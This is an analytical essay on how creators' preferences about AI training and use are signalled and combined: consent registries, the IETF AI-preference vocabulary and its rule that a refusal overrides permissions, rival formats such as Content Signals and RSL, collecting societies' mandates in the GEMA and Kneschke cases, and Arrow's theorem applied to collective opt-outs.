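These tools mostly record a yes or a no, but many people's wishes are more complicated. A musician may be happy for fans to make songs with her voice but object to advertisers using it. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that would let her state both wishes. It would check permission when someone asks a model to generate something, not only when a developer trains the model.

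The paper illustrates the system with the musician Grimes, who has let people use her voice on certain terms. Suppose a user asks for the song "Rolling in the Deep" in Grimes's voice. One AI agent identifies the song and the singer in the request. A second agent looks both up in a consent registry, where rightholders have entered their conditions. The song has no entry, which counts as a refusal. Grimes has an entry, but it allows her voice only with the user's own material. The system turns down the request and suggests one that her terms permit, such as using her voice with lyrics and a recording the user made. Grimes could change her conditions, withdraw them or set an end date.

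This would give her far more control than a line in robots.txt. Most artists would gain much less, because the system can only check requests that refer to a particular person. If a user asks for "a harbour at dawn", there is nobody to look up, even if the model learned from the photographer's pictures of harbours. Hutiri and colleagues acknowledge this limit and expect well-known artists to benefit most. They also leave open who should run the registry and what should happen when a song's writer and singer set conflicting conditions. They add that many artists oppose generative AI in their field whatever the terms. The researchers work for Sony AI, whose parent company owns a large music business, so it's not surprising that the proposal suits famous rightholders with staff to manage their rights.

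The burden on everyone else could be heavy. If the photographer had 2,000 pictures on three sites and had to answer separately for each of five uses, she would have to give 30,000 answers. At five seconds each, that would take more than 40 hours. This work is only worthwhile if her answers vary and developers can act on the differences. Developers mostly can't do that for training, so a simple yes or no, with exceptions for particular pictures, would give them nearly everything they could use.

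Detailed questions may also lead fewer people to answer. 17% of the artists responded to Squarespace's single option. If a long form had cut that to 10%, a host with 10,000 artists would have heard from 700 fewer of them and applied its default to them instead. Nottingham and Krishnan report that participants at the 2024 workshop had a similar worry and generally agreed that a complex vocabulary was unlikely to succeed.

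Platforms can let users state detailed preferences without requiring them to. ngerakines suggests extending Bluesky's proposal so that specific preferences inherit from general ones. A user could answer only one question about generative AI. Someone who doesn't mind an AI assistant looking up her posts, but objects to training on them, could add that exception. This seems better than a single switch or a long form, because only people with complicated wishes have to do extra work.

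Even when a platform lets people state their own wishes, each person still has to deal with copies on other sites and with platforms that never ask. Hutiri and colleagues cite research recommending collective or representative consent, in which an organisation would help creative professionals manage their opt-outs. That would save the photographer a lot of work, but she would again depend on an intermediary to state her wishes correctly.

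## What happens when signals conflict or lack the answer people want?

A picture can have several signals about AI attached to it, and they can conflict. The photographer might allow training in her picture's metadata while her platform disallows it in robots.txt. The IETF's working group on AI preferences has drafted a rule that a refusal overrides any permission. The group has also argued for nearly two years over which uses people should be able to allow or refuse, so some people can't express what they want even when no signals conflict.

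*A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) sets out the current proposal. The latest version, from September 2026, carries a warning that its contents "DO NOT REFLECT CONSENSUS" of the group, in whole or in part, so the details may still change. Even a finished standard would only help developers understand preferences, not oblige them to comply.

### Allowed, disallowed or unknown

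The draft has three categories of use. "AI training" means using content to change the learned parameters of a generative AI model. "AI use" means giving content to such a model as input when the user did not provide it directly, as when a chatbot looks up a web page to answer a question. "Search" means selecting content and directing people to its location, without summarising it. A declaring party can allow or disallow each use, or leave it out:

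```
train-ai=n, search=y
```

A developer that reads this line records training as disallowed, search as allowed and AI use as unknown. If there is no statement, all three are unknown. Keller and Thomson let developers decide how to treat an unknown preference. In the EU, an unknown preference will often amount to permission under the mining exception.

If someone tries to refuse AI training by typing "Train-AI=n", the capital letters make the whole line invalid, and every answer in it becomes unknown. If a line contains both "train-ai=n" and "train-ai=y", only the last one counts.

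The line also doesn't identify the person or company whose preference it expresses. Keller and Thomson note that a platform's line might express the platform's own preference, its users' preferences or a synthesis of several people's views.

### How the rule settles conflicts

Conflicts can arise even on one server. The IETF's *AI Preference Attachment* (2025), a companion draft, lets a server state a preference in robots.txt, in a header sent with each file, or both. A platform with many users could use headers to send each photographer's own preference with her pictures and avoid the size limit on robots.txt. Developers may also read metadata inside the picture, which someone else may have written.

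When a developer finds several statements about the same picture, it goes through three steps for each category of use:

1. If any statement disallows the use, the result is "disallowed".
2. Otherwise, if any statement allows the use, the result is "allowed".
3. Otherwise, the result is "unknown".

With two declaring parties, the rule gives these results:

| Photographer | Platform | Result |
|---|---|---|
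| Disallows | Allows | Disallowed |
| Allows | Disallows | Disallowed |
| Allows | No statement | Allowed |
| No statement | Allows | Allowed |
| No statement | No statement | Unknown |

A platform that refuses training across its whole site therefore can't allow training on a willing photographer's pictures by sending "train-ai=y" with them. It would have to drop the site-wide refusal and send a separate one for each user who objects.

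The rule is a fallback for developers that have no other way to resolve a conflict. Keller and Thomson note that a contract allowing the use would probably override a machine-readable refusal. This helps a publisher that can negotiate with AI companies far more than it helps a photographer those companies have never heard of.

### Everyone has a veto

Because one refusal is enough, every party that can attach a statement has a veto. Suppose that five can do so for each picture: the photographer, her studio, her picture agency, the platform and the network company that delivers the platform's pages. Each disallows training with probability 0.1, independently of the others. The chance that none of them does is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 0.59, so the result is "disallowed" 41% of the time:

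1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

The photographer refuses only 10% of the time, and she did not ask for about three quarters of the "disallowed" results. With ten parties, 65% of results would be refusals. A majority vote among the original five would produce a refusal less than 1% of the time, but would let the others overrule almost every photographer who objected.

In practice, declaring parties rarely decide independently. A studio may copy its agency's policy, and a platform may adopt its network company's default. The result would be "disallowed" 10% of the time if all five always refused the same pictures, and 50% of the time if their refusals never overlapped. However their decisions are related, adding a party can never make a "disallowed" result less likely.

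This rule helps authors who object to AI use. If the photographer's refusal reaches the developer, a permissive platform can't cancel it. But it hurts willing authors, who can't override a restrictive host. The dictionary that Badii and colleagues imagine, whose host blocks all AI systems, would stay off limits even if its editors attached their own permission.

The rule is reasonable when developers don't know who made each statement, because they then can't put the author's wish above the host's. As with platform defaults, a mistaken refusal is also usually easier to reverse than a mistaken permission. But the rule gives a software vendor's unchanged default as much weight as an author's considered objection.

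A veto also works only if the developer reads it. Keller and Thomson point out that a recipient won't know about a preference attached by a method it doesn't recognise. If a website strips the photographer's refusal from the metadata and its robots.txt file allows training, the developer sees only the permission.

Developers can also stop reading a signal. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* that sites relying on two older tags, NoArchive and NoCache, will lose their Microsoft AI opt-out on 1 March 2027 unless they switch to the new shared signal. Owners who don't hear about the change will lose their opt-out even if they still want it.

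### How the disputed uses left the list

The combining rule can only combine answers that the vocabulary offers. In May 2025, the working group adopted a proposal from Open Future, a think tank, as its starting point. Keller, who co-founded Open Future and co-edits the draft, describes how the group then split. He has a stake in the outcome, but the group's own records support the main points of his account.

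Publishers wanted to refuse uses that replace visits to their sites, especially AI summaries, while remaining in search results. According to the IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026), participants at a Toronto meeting cited data showing that crawling for AI answers was replacing traditional search traffic. Publishers also feared that garbled or misattributed answers, such as "Frankenstein recipes", would damage their brands.

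AI developers opposed extending the list from training to the use of content by finished models. Those that also run search engines argued that search now relies so heavily on AI that they couldn't include content whose owners refuse AI uses, including training. Under the September draft, permission for search covers training models used only for search, even if the same line refuses AI training. This addresses the technical part of the objection, but the draft doesn't settle whether a search company may make AI summaries a condition of appearing in its results.

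Public-interest groups worried on behalf of readers and researchers that preferences about finished models could restrict free expression and give site owners more control over public information than copyright does. The version Keller and Thomson published in December 2025 listed cases in which someone might reasonably ignore a preference, such as generating captions for disabled people or preserving old websites. In Toronto, one participant wanted to keep such a list to reassure cautious libraries and universities, but another objected that the group had no mandate to write exceptions. The September 2026 version has no such list.

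The groups also disagreed about a catch-all category. Its supporters had seen generative AI arrive before they could refuse it, and wanted to refuse future uses in advance. In the minutes of the IETF's *AIPREF Working Group Interim Meeting* (2025), one of the group's chairs argued that a catch-all lets people refuse everything and then allow only the uses they understand. Critics feared that it would also block harmless uses that nobody had thought of. Both sides have a point, since people can't have a considered view of a use that doesn't exist yet. Without a catch-all, however, people's preferences about each new use start out unknown, and developers decide how to interpret that.

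Participants did not resolve these disputes at meetings in Zurich and Montreal, so at the end of 2025 the chairs removed several of the controversial categories. This left only search and the training of foundation models, which are large models with many uses. The chairs told a meeting in March 2026 that they were trying to finish a "Minimum Viable Product", according to the IETF's minutes. The version that Keller and Thomson published on 19 August still had only two categories. "AI use" returned in September, but Cooper reported in November that the group was still arguing about it.

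Even the category that survived kept changing in definition. In December 2025, "train-ai=n" meant refusing the training of foundation models. In Toronto, most people in the room preferred a definition covering AI models in general, but the August version covered only models used to generate synthetic content. The September version also excludes training a model for exclusively non-generative tasks. A site owner who adopted the line in December and never edited it would have been refusing something different by September.

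### What a missing answer does

Suppose the photographer welcomes search, objects to training and doesn't want image generators to look up her pictures for reference. The August list lets her state the first two wishes but not the third, so developers would see her preference on reference use as unknown, even though she firmly objects to it. A list with a single switch for all automated uses would force her to give up search or accept every use.

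When the answer people want is missing, the answers they give can also be distorted. Participants in the March meeting worried that search engines might drop sites that refused training. If an owner believes this, their "yes" to training is poor evidence of what they want, as it would have been under Cloudflare's July plan.

Regulators can supply an answer when a standards group can't agree on one. Digiday's *Google’s AI opt-out leaves publishers with a choice they can’t safely use* describes a June 2026 ruling by the CMA, Britain's competition regulator, that requires Google to let publishers refuse the use of their content in AI search features. Google had nine months to make the changes and said it would offer the setting worldwide. The ruling gives site owners an option they lacked, but it covers only Google, and Digiday says publishers remained unsure how much protection it would give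 them.

The shared signal that four large AI companies backed in October covers only training. Kelley, in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, designed it to fit the existing robots.txt grammar so that many crawlers already in use could read it. Cooper points out that Google and Microsoft, which together have almost all of the web search market, could have backed an equally simple way to state "search: yes; AI training: no".

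The companies also give the signal different meanings. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* describes it as a preference about "foundational generative AI training". Rijo reports that Google will also apply it to grounding, in which Gemini models draw on outside content when they answer. A website owner who objects to training but wants Gemini to use her pages in its answers therefore can't express both preferences with the shared signal alone.

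### Other lists fill the gap

While the working group argued, companies published their own vocabularies. In September 2025, Cloudflare launched Content Signals, which adds a line to robots.txt stating preferences for search, AI input and AI training. AI input roughly corresponds to the "AI use" category that the IETF group removed and later restored. Keller predicted that Content Signals could become a de facto standard because infrastructure companies can act faster than standards bodies. Shoptet's use of the format for its default supports his prediction.

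The Really Simple Licensing (RSL) format goes further by letting a site state licence terms and prices as well as permissions. Its first version, in mid-2025, drew on an IETF draft. By September its developers had removed the reference to that draft and switched to Cloudflare's terms, adding a catch-all. Version 1.0 also has a separate category for storing content in an AI system's index.

The lists differ in which wishes they can express:

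| List | Training | Input for AI answers | Search | Catch-all for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IETF draft, August 2026 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| IETF draft, September 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Content Signals | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| RSL 1.0 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A list can gain categories without becoming more representative. Keller observes that RSL's visible supporters are mostly American online publishers and companies that deliver web traffic, and that its documentation pays little attention to users' rights. He also warns that payment systems favour organisations with the staff to manage them. Keller isn't neutral, since his think tank wrote the rival proposal. He acknowledges that Creative Commons supports RSL and that Cloudflare has submitted its vocabulary to the IETF group. But he points to a real gap, because publishers' interests shaped the list of answers and many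 of the people whose work is on their sites had no part in it.

RSL allows an answer between yes and no. The Human Consent Foundation's *Protect Human Creativity*, from an organisation formerly called RSL Media, similarly lets individuals choose "allowed", "allowed with terms" or "prohibited". Developers can respect a payment term even in training, because they can pay for a picture beforehand and then use it like any other.

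A host's choice of list can have legal consequences too. The Content Signals text states that any restriction expresses a reservation of rights under Article 4 of the EU directive, and RSL's optional default terms say the same. A platform that adopts either text may therefore be claiming to reserve rights in its users' pictures, whether or not it has the authority.

### What a signal would have to carry

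To tell an author's wish from a host's setting, a developer would need to know who made the statement, what authority they had and which works and uses it covers. The IETF format has room for such details because each answer can carry extra parameters. A platform's default might then look like this:

```
train-ai=n;set-by=platform;basis=default;covers=all-accounts
```

These parameters are invented. The September draft defines none, and it tells recipients to ignore any they don't recognise. But if developers did understand them, they could replace the veto with a rule that lets a photographer's own "yes" override the platform's untouched default, while still upholding a refusal she had chosen herself.

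The labels would also have to be trustworthy. A platform that wanted its refusals to count for more could mark every default as the user's choice. Developers would need some form of authentication, such as a signature from the photographer's account or a record of when she answered, which robots.txt doesn't provide. Authentication would also slow crawlers down and might reveal the identities of pseudonymous publishers.

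Authority is harder to establish than identity. EDRLab, a digital publishing organisation that took part in the Toronto meeting, reports that the group assumes preferences come from copyright holders but doesn't specify this, because works can reach the web through complex distribution chains. The photographer may have given an agency exclusive rights to her picture, and the agency may refuse training even though she would welcome it. A signal that identified both would show the developer what she wants, but her contract with the agency would determine whose preference counts.

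## When may an institution speak for its members?

A contract can give a picture agency or a collecting society the legal power to answer for a photographer, but that answer may not be the one she would have given. Political theorists have long distinguished between a delegate, who passes on the instructions of the people they represent, and a trustee, who decides what is good for those people even if they have asked for something else. In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), Hanna Pitkin argued that neither role is enough on its own, because someone who only repeats instructions is a messenger, and someone who ignores people's wishes is looking after them rather than representing them. In her view, a representative may use judgement, but must act in people's interests, stay responsive to them, and have a good explanation for going against their wishes.

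A collecting society acting purely as a delegate would ask every member about AI training and pass on each answer. One acting purely as a trustee might refuse training for all of them because it expected the refusal to make developers negotiate. Real societies combine the two roles, with members voting on the society's powers and managers deciding how to use them.

### Four tests

Pitkin also criticised two common accounts of what makes someone a representative. On one account, it is enough that people gave that person authority beforehand. On the other, it is enough that they can hold the person to account afterwards. She objected that neither covers what the representative does in between. Her subject was politics, but her discussion suggests three tests for an institution that issues an AI preference signal, and the problem of members who disagree adds a fourth:

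- Authorisation: did the members give the institution the power to make this statement before it made it?
- Knowledge: does the institution have evidence of what they want done about AI training in particular?
- Accountability: can they find out what it has said for them, and change its policy or its leaders?
- Exit: can a member who disagrees withdraw her work from the statement without giving up everything else that the institution does for her?

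Members need a way out because one statement for many people will be wrong for some of them, even if the institution does well on the other tests. The evidence an institution needs depends on what it claims. If it says that its members don't want their work in training data, it needs evidence that they don't. If it says only that refusing is in their interest, it needs less evidence of what they want, but it owes them a better explanation and an easier way out.

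### GEMA's mandate

GEMA is the German society that manages music rights for composers, lyricists and publishers. In May 2022, its members' assembly changed the standard contract so that GEMA could declare the EU opt-out on their behalf. According to GEMA's *Text and data mining*, the opt-out covers commercial mining of its repertoire, including to train generative AI. Broadcasters, online services and other licensees have to declare the same opt-out in machine-readable form when they make the music available, so it is meant to reach many websites that GEMA doesn't run.

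This is a far better mandate than a platform default has, because the members' own assembly voted for it. But GEMA says it published its refusal as soon as the German opt-out rule came into force in June 2021, about eleven months before the assembly. It therefore seems to have spoken for its members before obtaining their express authority.

The vote is also weak evidence of what members thought about generative AI. ChatGPT came out six months after the assembly, and GEMA later argued in court that neither the public nor rightholders had been aware of such models before then. If so, the members who voted for the new clause can hardly have had a view on training them. GEMA also cites a study it commissioned with its French counterpart, SACEM, which found that AI affects fair pay and creators' livelihoods. But a composer who fears for her income might want either to keep her songs out of training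 or to be paid for letting them in.

GEMA does better on accountability, since a later assembly can change the contract again. Members also have a means of exit, because the EU's 2014 directive on collecting societies lets them withdraw categories of rights on no more than six months' notice. This helps less if a society doesn't treat AI as a separate category, since a composer who disagrees about training might then have to withdraw all her online rights and lose the income they bring.

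### Two judgments in Munich

*Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), a ruling by the Munich regional court LG München I, concerns nine German song lyrics that OpenAI's models could reproduce. In late 2024, the collecting society GEMA supplemented its standard contract by signing extra agreements with the lyricists and their publishers to remove any legal doubt. The lyricists granted GEMA the exclusive right to use their lyrics in AI systems, including for training.

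OpenAI argued that GEMA hadn't shown an unbroken chain of rights, that the lyricists couldn't tell from the agreements how much power they were giving away, and that GEMA had no right to declare the opt-out. The court found that GEMA was entitled to sue, relying on the agreements that the lyricists had signed by hand. It reasoned that the lyricists knew what these covered because the parties had made them for this dispute. The signed agreements are good evidence of authorisation for nine songs, but the ruling leaves open whether the assembly's vote would have been enough for members who never signed a separate agreement.

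GEMA could also win without a ruling on whether its opt-out was valid. The court found that the models had memorised the lyrics. It held that the mining exception covers copying to prepare texts for analysis, but not copies that remain in the model. An opt-out matters only where the exception would otherwise apply, and GEMA had not sued over the preparatory copies. The court's database lists an appeal.

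Even a properly authorised refusal can fail to reach a crawler, as the arguments about the opt-out show. A crawler looks for instructions about the site it is visiting, so it can miss a refusal that GEMA makes for songs wherever they appear. OpenAI said that it had respected robots.txt, and that every lyric came from a site with no such file or with one that let CCBot in. GEMA had published its refusal on its own website, since 2024 in the legal notice. It argued that robots.txt can exclude directories and addresses but can't identify particular works.

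GEMA also sued Suno, an American company whose service generates songs from text prompts. In July 2026, LG München I (2026) upheld most of GEMA's claims over six songs. This time, one of the three composers of "Big in Japan" and "Forever Young" had not signed the extra agreements, and Suno argued that the agreements for those songs were invalid because co-authors have to exercise their rights together.

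The court treated permission and refusal differently. Two of a song's three composers couldn't grant GEMA exclusive AI rights in it. But any co-author may sue alone to stop an outsider from infringing the shared copyright, so the two could authorise GEMA to do that for them. The court saw no undue harm to the third composer because the claim was against Suno. An institution may therefore need less support to enforce a refusal than to sell a licence. The IETF draft's combining rule also favours refusals.

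Suno also claimed that the extra agreements needed a majority vote in GEMA's assembly. The court disagreed, because only a change to the general contract requires one. GEMA can get authority through a vote on the contract or through individual signatures. A signature is much better evidence of what a composer wants, but collecting signatures takes a lot of work. For the six songs, GEMA had to approach publishers and heirs as well as composers. One composer's daughter and former manager signed for him, and another's son signed for his late father.

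OpenAI had also questioned GEMA's motives. It argued that a collecting society has to grant licences on reasonable terms and so has no real interest in stopping anyone. It accused GEMA of suing to impose a licensing model. LG München I rejected this, finding that a society has an interest both in granting licences and in preventing unlicensed use. That seems right, but it affects how we should read GEMA's refusal. GEMA invites companies that want to mine its repertoire to contact it, so its "no" means "not without a licence". The same statement covers composers who would never agree to training and composers who would agree for a fee, and only the second group should be happy if GEMA then sells a licence.

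### VG Bild-Kunst's package

VG Bild-Kunst, the German society for visual artists, was open with its members about the link between refusing and licensing. Before their assembly in July 2024, its board proposed in *Antrag 9 Erklärung des Rechtevorbehalts für kommerzielles TDM* (2024) that members give the society the rights to declare the opt-out and to license mining. The board explained that developers would need a licence once the opt-out was in place, and that only collective licensing made sense. The society's *Antrag 12 Rechteeinräumung zum Training großer Sprachmodelle (KI)* (2024) went further and would have members transfer the rights to use their works for AI training and to offer the trained models.

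Both motions applied only to fine artists, but each had a wider version that also covered the society's second professional group, which includes photographers and illustrators. The plan was to vote on the wider versions first. If the second group rejected them, the fine artists could still adopt the narrower ones. That way, neither group would have to accept the other's answer if they disagreed.

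However, the first motion did not let members vote separately on refusing and licensing. Suppose 100 members vote on it. Forty want the opt-out but no licences, 35 want both, and 25 want neither. If the 40 care most about the opt-out, they vote yes and the motion passes 75 to 25, even though 65 members oppose licensing. The result would be sound legal authority for both powers but poor evidence that members wanted licensing.

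The board explained itself well. It told members that the legal position was unclear, gave its reasons, and let them vote electronically in advance. It also said that a member who wanted no collective AI licensing could decline the change to her own contract or take the rights back later. But it described this as a choice for someone who wants no collective licence for any work or use. It offered no obvious way for a photographer to license her landscapes but withhold her portraits.

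### Licences that cover non-members

VG Bild-Kunst said that an AI licence would only make sense as an extended collective licence, which also covers non-members. Otherwise, the society would have to give each developer a list of all the works included. With an extended licence, a developer who finds a picture online can assume it is covered unless its author has opted out, rather than having to work out whether the author is a member.

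Members first transfer the necessary rights to the society. The society then announces the planned licence on its website and gives outsiders a chance to object. If they don't object, the licence covers their work as well as the members'. The EU's copyright directive allows this only where the society is sufficiently representative and where getting permission from each rightholder would typically be impractical. It also requires equal treatment for outsiders.

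Under the four tests, an outsider depends almost entirely on exit, because she has authorised nothing, she can't vote in the assembly, and the society hasn't asked her what she wants. Suppose a licence would cover 70,000 outsiders, 20% of whom object to AI training. If 5% of the objectors see the notice and respond, 700 people opt out and the society licenses the work of the other 13,300 against their wishes. The 5% is invented, but people can easily miss a notice on the website of a society they never joined.

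Even without an extended licence, a developer may be able to copy an outsider's pictures under the mining exception without paying, if she has not reserved her rights. A licence that developers took up could bring her some money for that use. That would help outsiders who mainly want payment. It would do nothing for those who object to training itself, and it could make their position worse. An outsider who has already refused through robots.txt might have to refuse again, this time to the society, because a licence can override a machine-readable refusal.

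### Kneschke v LAION

A picture agency usually has commercial contracts with its photographers and no members' assembly. Whether an agency's refusal counts as its photographers' refusal came up in *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V.*, in which a German stock photographer sued the nonprofit behind the LAION-5B dataset. CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026) reproduces the court's summary of the facts. In the second half of 2021, LAION took an existing list of web addresses and captions, downloaded the pictures, and used software to check whether each caption fitted its picture. The finished dataset contained the 5.85 billion pairs that matched. LAION had downloaded a preview of Kneschke's photograph from the website of an agency that barred access by "automated programs, applets, bots or the like".

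Hamburg's appeal court, the Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht, ruled against Kneschke on 10 December 2025. According to its press release, *KI und Urheberrecht* (2025), he had used an agency to market his pictures, so the agency's reservation counted as his own. But German law requires reservations for online works to be machine-readable. Kneschke had not shown that a sentence in ordinary language met this requirement in 2021, so the reservation had no effect.

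The agency had barred the downloading that Kneschke objected to, but in a form that didn't count, and he bore the consequences. An institution can pass all four tests and still fail its members in this way. A photographer can hold a careless agency accountable afterwards by leaving it, but that won't undo a download from 2021.

The court attributed the reservation to Kneschke because he had used the agency, not because he shared its view. The same reasoning seems to apply to a photographer who welcomed AI training. The agency's reservation also banned bots of every kind, and the agency may have adopted it to protect its website or its sales. It is therefore weak evidence of the agency's own view of AI, and even weaker evidence of its photographers' views.

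Platforms would find it harder to rely on this reasoning, because photographers don't usually engage them to market their pictures. In the Suno case, GEMA argued that YouTube's robots.txt file and terms of use had reserved rights in the songs. Suno replied that YouTube held only non-exclusive rights and so could not make an effective reservation.

Deutschlandfunk's *Fotograf klagt am Bundesgerichtshof gegen KI-Training* (2026) reported that the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, was hearing the case on 3 September 2026. The decision, which Zeitgeistish expects on 17 December, may not settle who can speak for a photographer. The Hamburg court's second reason for ruling against Kneschke was that LAION had copied the picture for scientific research, which an opt-out can't prevent. If the federal judges agree, they can dismiss his appeal without deciding whose reservation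 it was or what form it needed.

### Asking authors first

An institution can avoid much of this guesswork by asking its members. The Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society (ALCS), which collects royalties for writers in Britain, surveyed its members about AI in 2024. About 13,500 replied, roughly a tenth of the membership. More than nine in ten said developers should ask for permission and pay. About four in five said they would want to join a collective licence where individual permission wasn't practical.

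These answers are more informative than a line in robots.txt because they include a second choice. Many of these writers would rather decide for themselves, but would accept a collective licence if they couldn't. But the low response rate limits what ALCS can conclude. If 10% of members reply and 80% of those favour a collective licence, the society knows of support from only 8% of its membership. The true figure could in principle be anything from 8% to 98%. It is unlikely to be near either end, but writers who reply to a survey about AI probably feel more strongly about it than those who don't. The roughly one in five respondents who did not back a collective licence would still need a way to opt out.

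Some publishers have made AI deals without asking their authors. In May 2024, Informa, which owns the academic publisher Taylor & Francis, announced an agreement that gave Microsoft access to its content for AI, with an initial payment of $10 million. Some authors complained that the publisher had not told them or let them opt out. Informa may well have had the legal authority to do this, because academic authors often sign broad rights over to their publishers. But a contract signed before generative AI existed does not show whether an author wants her book in a language model, and an author who learns of a deal from the news cannot leave beforehand.

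HarperCollins showed later that year that a publisher can ask authors for permission before licensing their books for AI. It offered them $2,500 per title for a three-year licence to selected nonfiction books, and included only those who agreed. Asking was easier because the deal covered a limited set of books. A society that wants to license millions of pictures can't negotiate over each one, but it can ask each member for permission when she joins or renews her contract.

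### The case for collective licensing

Collecting societies reply that individual control is worth little if people can't use it. VG Bild-Kunst doubted that many artists could keep AI clauses out of their contracts with clients and producers, or take action against unlicensed training. Some large picture agencies and publishers had already signed licences with AI companies. The society believes collective management gives artists a better chance of at least some payment and spreads the cost of enforcement among its members.

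The enforcement argument is strong. To document Suno's copying, GEMA's staff and lawyers entered 338 prompts over several months, and GEMA submitted expert reports on the songs' melody, harmony and rhythm. Few composers could afford to do that for one song. Kneschke's case shows that an individual can reach the highest court, but most photographers won't try.

The case for payment is less certain. The Munich court held that both OpenAI and Suno owe damages, but GEMA still has to obtain the money for its members. Each person's share may also be small. If a developer paid a society €10 million and the society kept 15% for its costs, 170,000 rightholders would get an average of €50 each. A photographer who wanted some income might accept that, but one who objected to training would probably not feel that €50 made up for it.

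Both are arguments a trustee would make. They give a society good reason to offer collective licences, but they don't show that its members want them or justify making it hard to leave. A society can let some members leave and still sue on behalf of those who stay. But it has a financial reason to discourage members from leaving, because developers will pay more for a complete repertoire. Members therefore have reason to insist on clear notice and an easy exit before they give the society the right to license their work.

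## What is lost when many preferences become one answer?

Even if a collecting society asked every member about AI training and all of them replied, it would still have to turn their replies into one policy. Social choice theory, the study of how groups combine individual preferences, shows that this step alone can misrepresent people, even when they all understand the question and answer honestly.

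### A missing option

Suppose that a platform has 100 photographers and three possible policies: refusing AI use, allowing it on conditions such as a fee, and allowing it freely. The photographers rank them like this:

| Photographers | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Refusal | Conditional use | Free use |
| 35 | Free use | Conditional use | Refusal |
| 25 | Conditional use | Refusal | Free use |

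The platform's signal allows only yes or no, so the platform asks the 100 people to choose between refusal and free use. Refusal wins by 65 to 35, because the 25 who want conditions would rather refuse than give their work away. But 60 people prefer conditional use to refusal, and 65 prefer it to free use, so it would win a direct vote against either alternative. The platform never offered it. In a thesis on referendums, Ropponen warns that the choice of options affects the result and can leave some groups without the one they want.

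Adding the third option to the ballot may not be enough. Under plurality, where each photographer names only a favourite, refusal wins again with 40 votes and conditional use comes last with 25. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, compare plurality with rules that use the whole ranking. Copeland's rule picks the option that wins the most head-to-head contests, which here is conditional use. Borda's rule gives points for each place, here two for a first choice and one for a second, and conditional use also wins, with 125 points to 105 for refusal and 70 for free use.

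Plurality voting also gives people a reason to hide what they want. The 35 who favour free use could all vote for conditional use, which would then win by 60 to 40. They would get their second choice instead of their last, but the platform would record no support for free use.

Suppose the first choices stay the same, but the 35 would rather refuse than charge, because they think only the largest companies could pay, and the 25 who want a fee would rather work for nothing than be left out. Refusal now beats conditional use by 75 to 25, conditional use beats free use by 65 to 35, and free use beats refusal by 60 to 40. Whichever policy the platform adopts, at least 60 photographers would prefer the same alternative. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described cycles like this in 1785. A platform that records only first choices sees 40, 35 and 25 in both cases, so it can't tell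 whether a compromise is available.

### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow, in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), asked whether a better rule could avoid such circles. He looked for a rule that turns the members' rankings into a ranking for the group. The group's ranking has to be complete, so that it puts any two options in order or declares a tie. It also has to be consistent: a group that prefers refusal to conditional use, and conditional use to free use, must prefer refusal to free use. Arrow added five conditions:

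- The rule must produce a group ranking for every set of rankings that the members might have.
- If an option rises in some members' rankings and nothing else changes, it must stay ahead of every option it already beat.
- The group's choice among some options must depend only on how the members rank those options.
- The rule must not fix the result for any pair of options in advance, whatever the members want.
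- No member may be a dictator, whose preference between any two options always becomes the group's.

Arrow proved that no rule can meet all of these conditions for a finite group of two or more members who may each rank three or more options in any order. *The Possibility of Social Choice* (Sen, 1999) summarises a later version, in which Arrow replaced the second and fourth conditions with the simpler one that the group must prefer one option to another if everyone in it does.

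Intermediaries often break these conditions. The portfolio host Carbonmade, whose artists couldn't remove its refusal of AI crawlers, broke the fourth, because the result would have been the same even if every artist had wanted the opposite. Borda's rule breaks the third, as this example adapted from Arrow's paper shows. Three photographers own an archive and rank four policies. Two of them put a €100 licence first, then a €50 licence, refusal and free use. The third photographer thinks nobody should sell art to AI companies, so she ranks refusal first, then free use, the €100 licence and the €50 licence. A first place earns four points, a second earns three, and so on, so the €100 licence beats refusal by 10 points to 8. If the photographers drop the €50 licence, a first place earns three points, and the €100 licence and refusal tie at 7. All three photographers ranked the €50 licence below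 the €100 one, yet removing it changed the outcome.

Arrow's proof for two people can be shown with Ana and Ben, who share a studio that needs one policy. The conditions imply that when both prefer one option to another, the studio's ranking must place that option higher too. Suppose the ranking also follows Ana's whenever she prefers refusal to conditional use and Ben prefers the reverse. Let Ana rank refusal first, then conditional use, then free use, while Ben ranks conditional use first, then free use, then refusal. The studio's ranking places refusal above conditional use, because it follows Ana's, and conditional use above free use, because Ana and Ben both do. To be consistent, it must place refusal above free use, although only Ana does. Under the third condition, Ana must then win every disagreement about that pair. Repeating the argument for the other pairs shows that she is a dictator.

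The studio therefore can't take sides and has to treat every disagreement as a tie. But suppose Ana keeps her ranking and Ben now ranks free use first, then refusal, then conditional use. Both prefer refusal to conditional use. They disagree about conditional use and free use, so those two tie, and refusal must rank above free use. But they also disagree about refusal and free use, so those must tie as well. No ranking satisfies both requirements. Arrow's result holds for larger groups too.

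The theorem shows only that no rule of this kind works for all possible rankings, so a particular group may not get stuck. In the first example, a circle is impossible because nobody ranked conditional use last. For refusal to beat conditional use and free use to beat refusal, one majority of the photographers would have to rank refusal first and another would have to prefer free use to refusal. Any two majorities of the same 100 people overlap, but nobody can hold both of these views. A similar argument rules out a circle in the other direction.

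The theorem also doesn't apply to a vote between two options, where majority rule meets all of Arrow's conditions. A yes-or-no signal therefore avoids the problem, but only because someone has already chosen the two options. The theorem doesn't imply that all rules are equally bad, since a rule that rarely breaks one condition may still be better than one that ignores half the members.

Finally, Arrow assumed that a rule can't compare how much different people care. Sen traces this restriction to the 1930s, when the economist Lionel Robbins persuaded many colleagues that such comparisons had no scientific basis. According to the Nobel Prize press release on Sen's award, he showed how different assumptions about comparing people's welfare affect whether a consistent, non-dictatorial rule exists.

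### Bundling different uses

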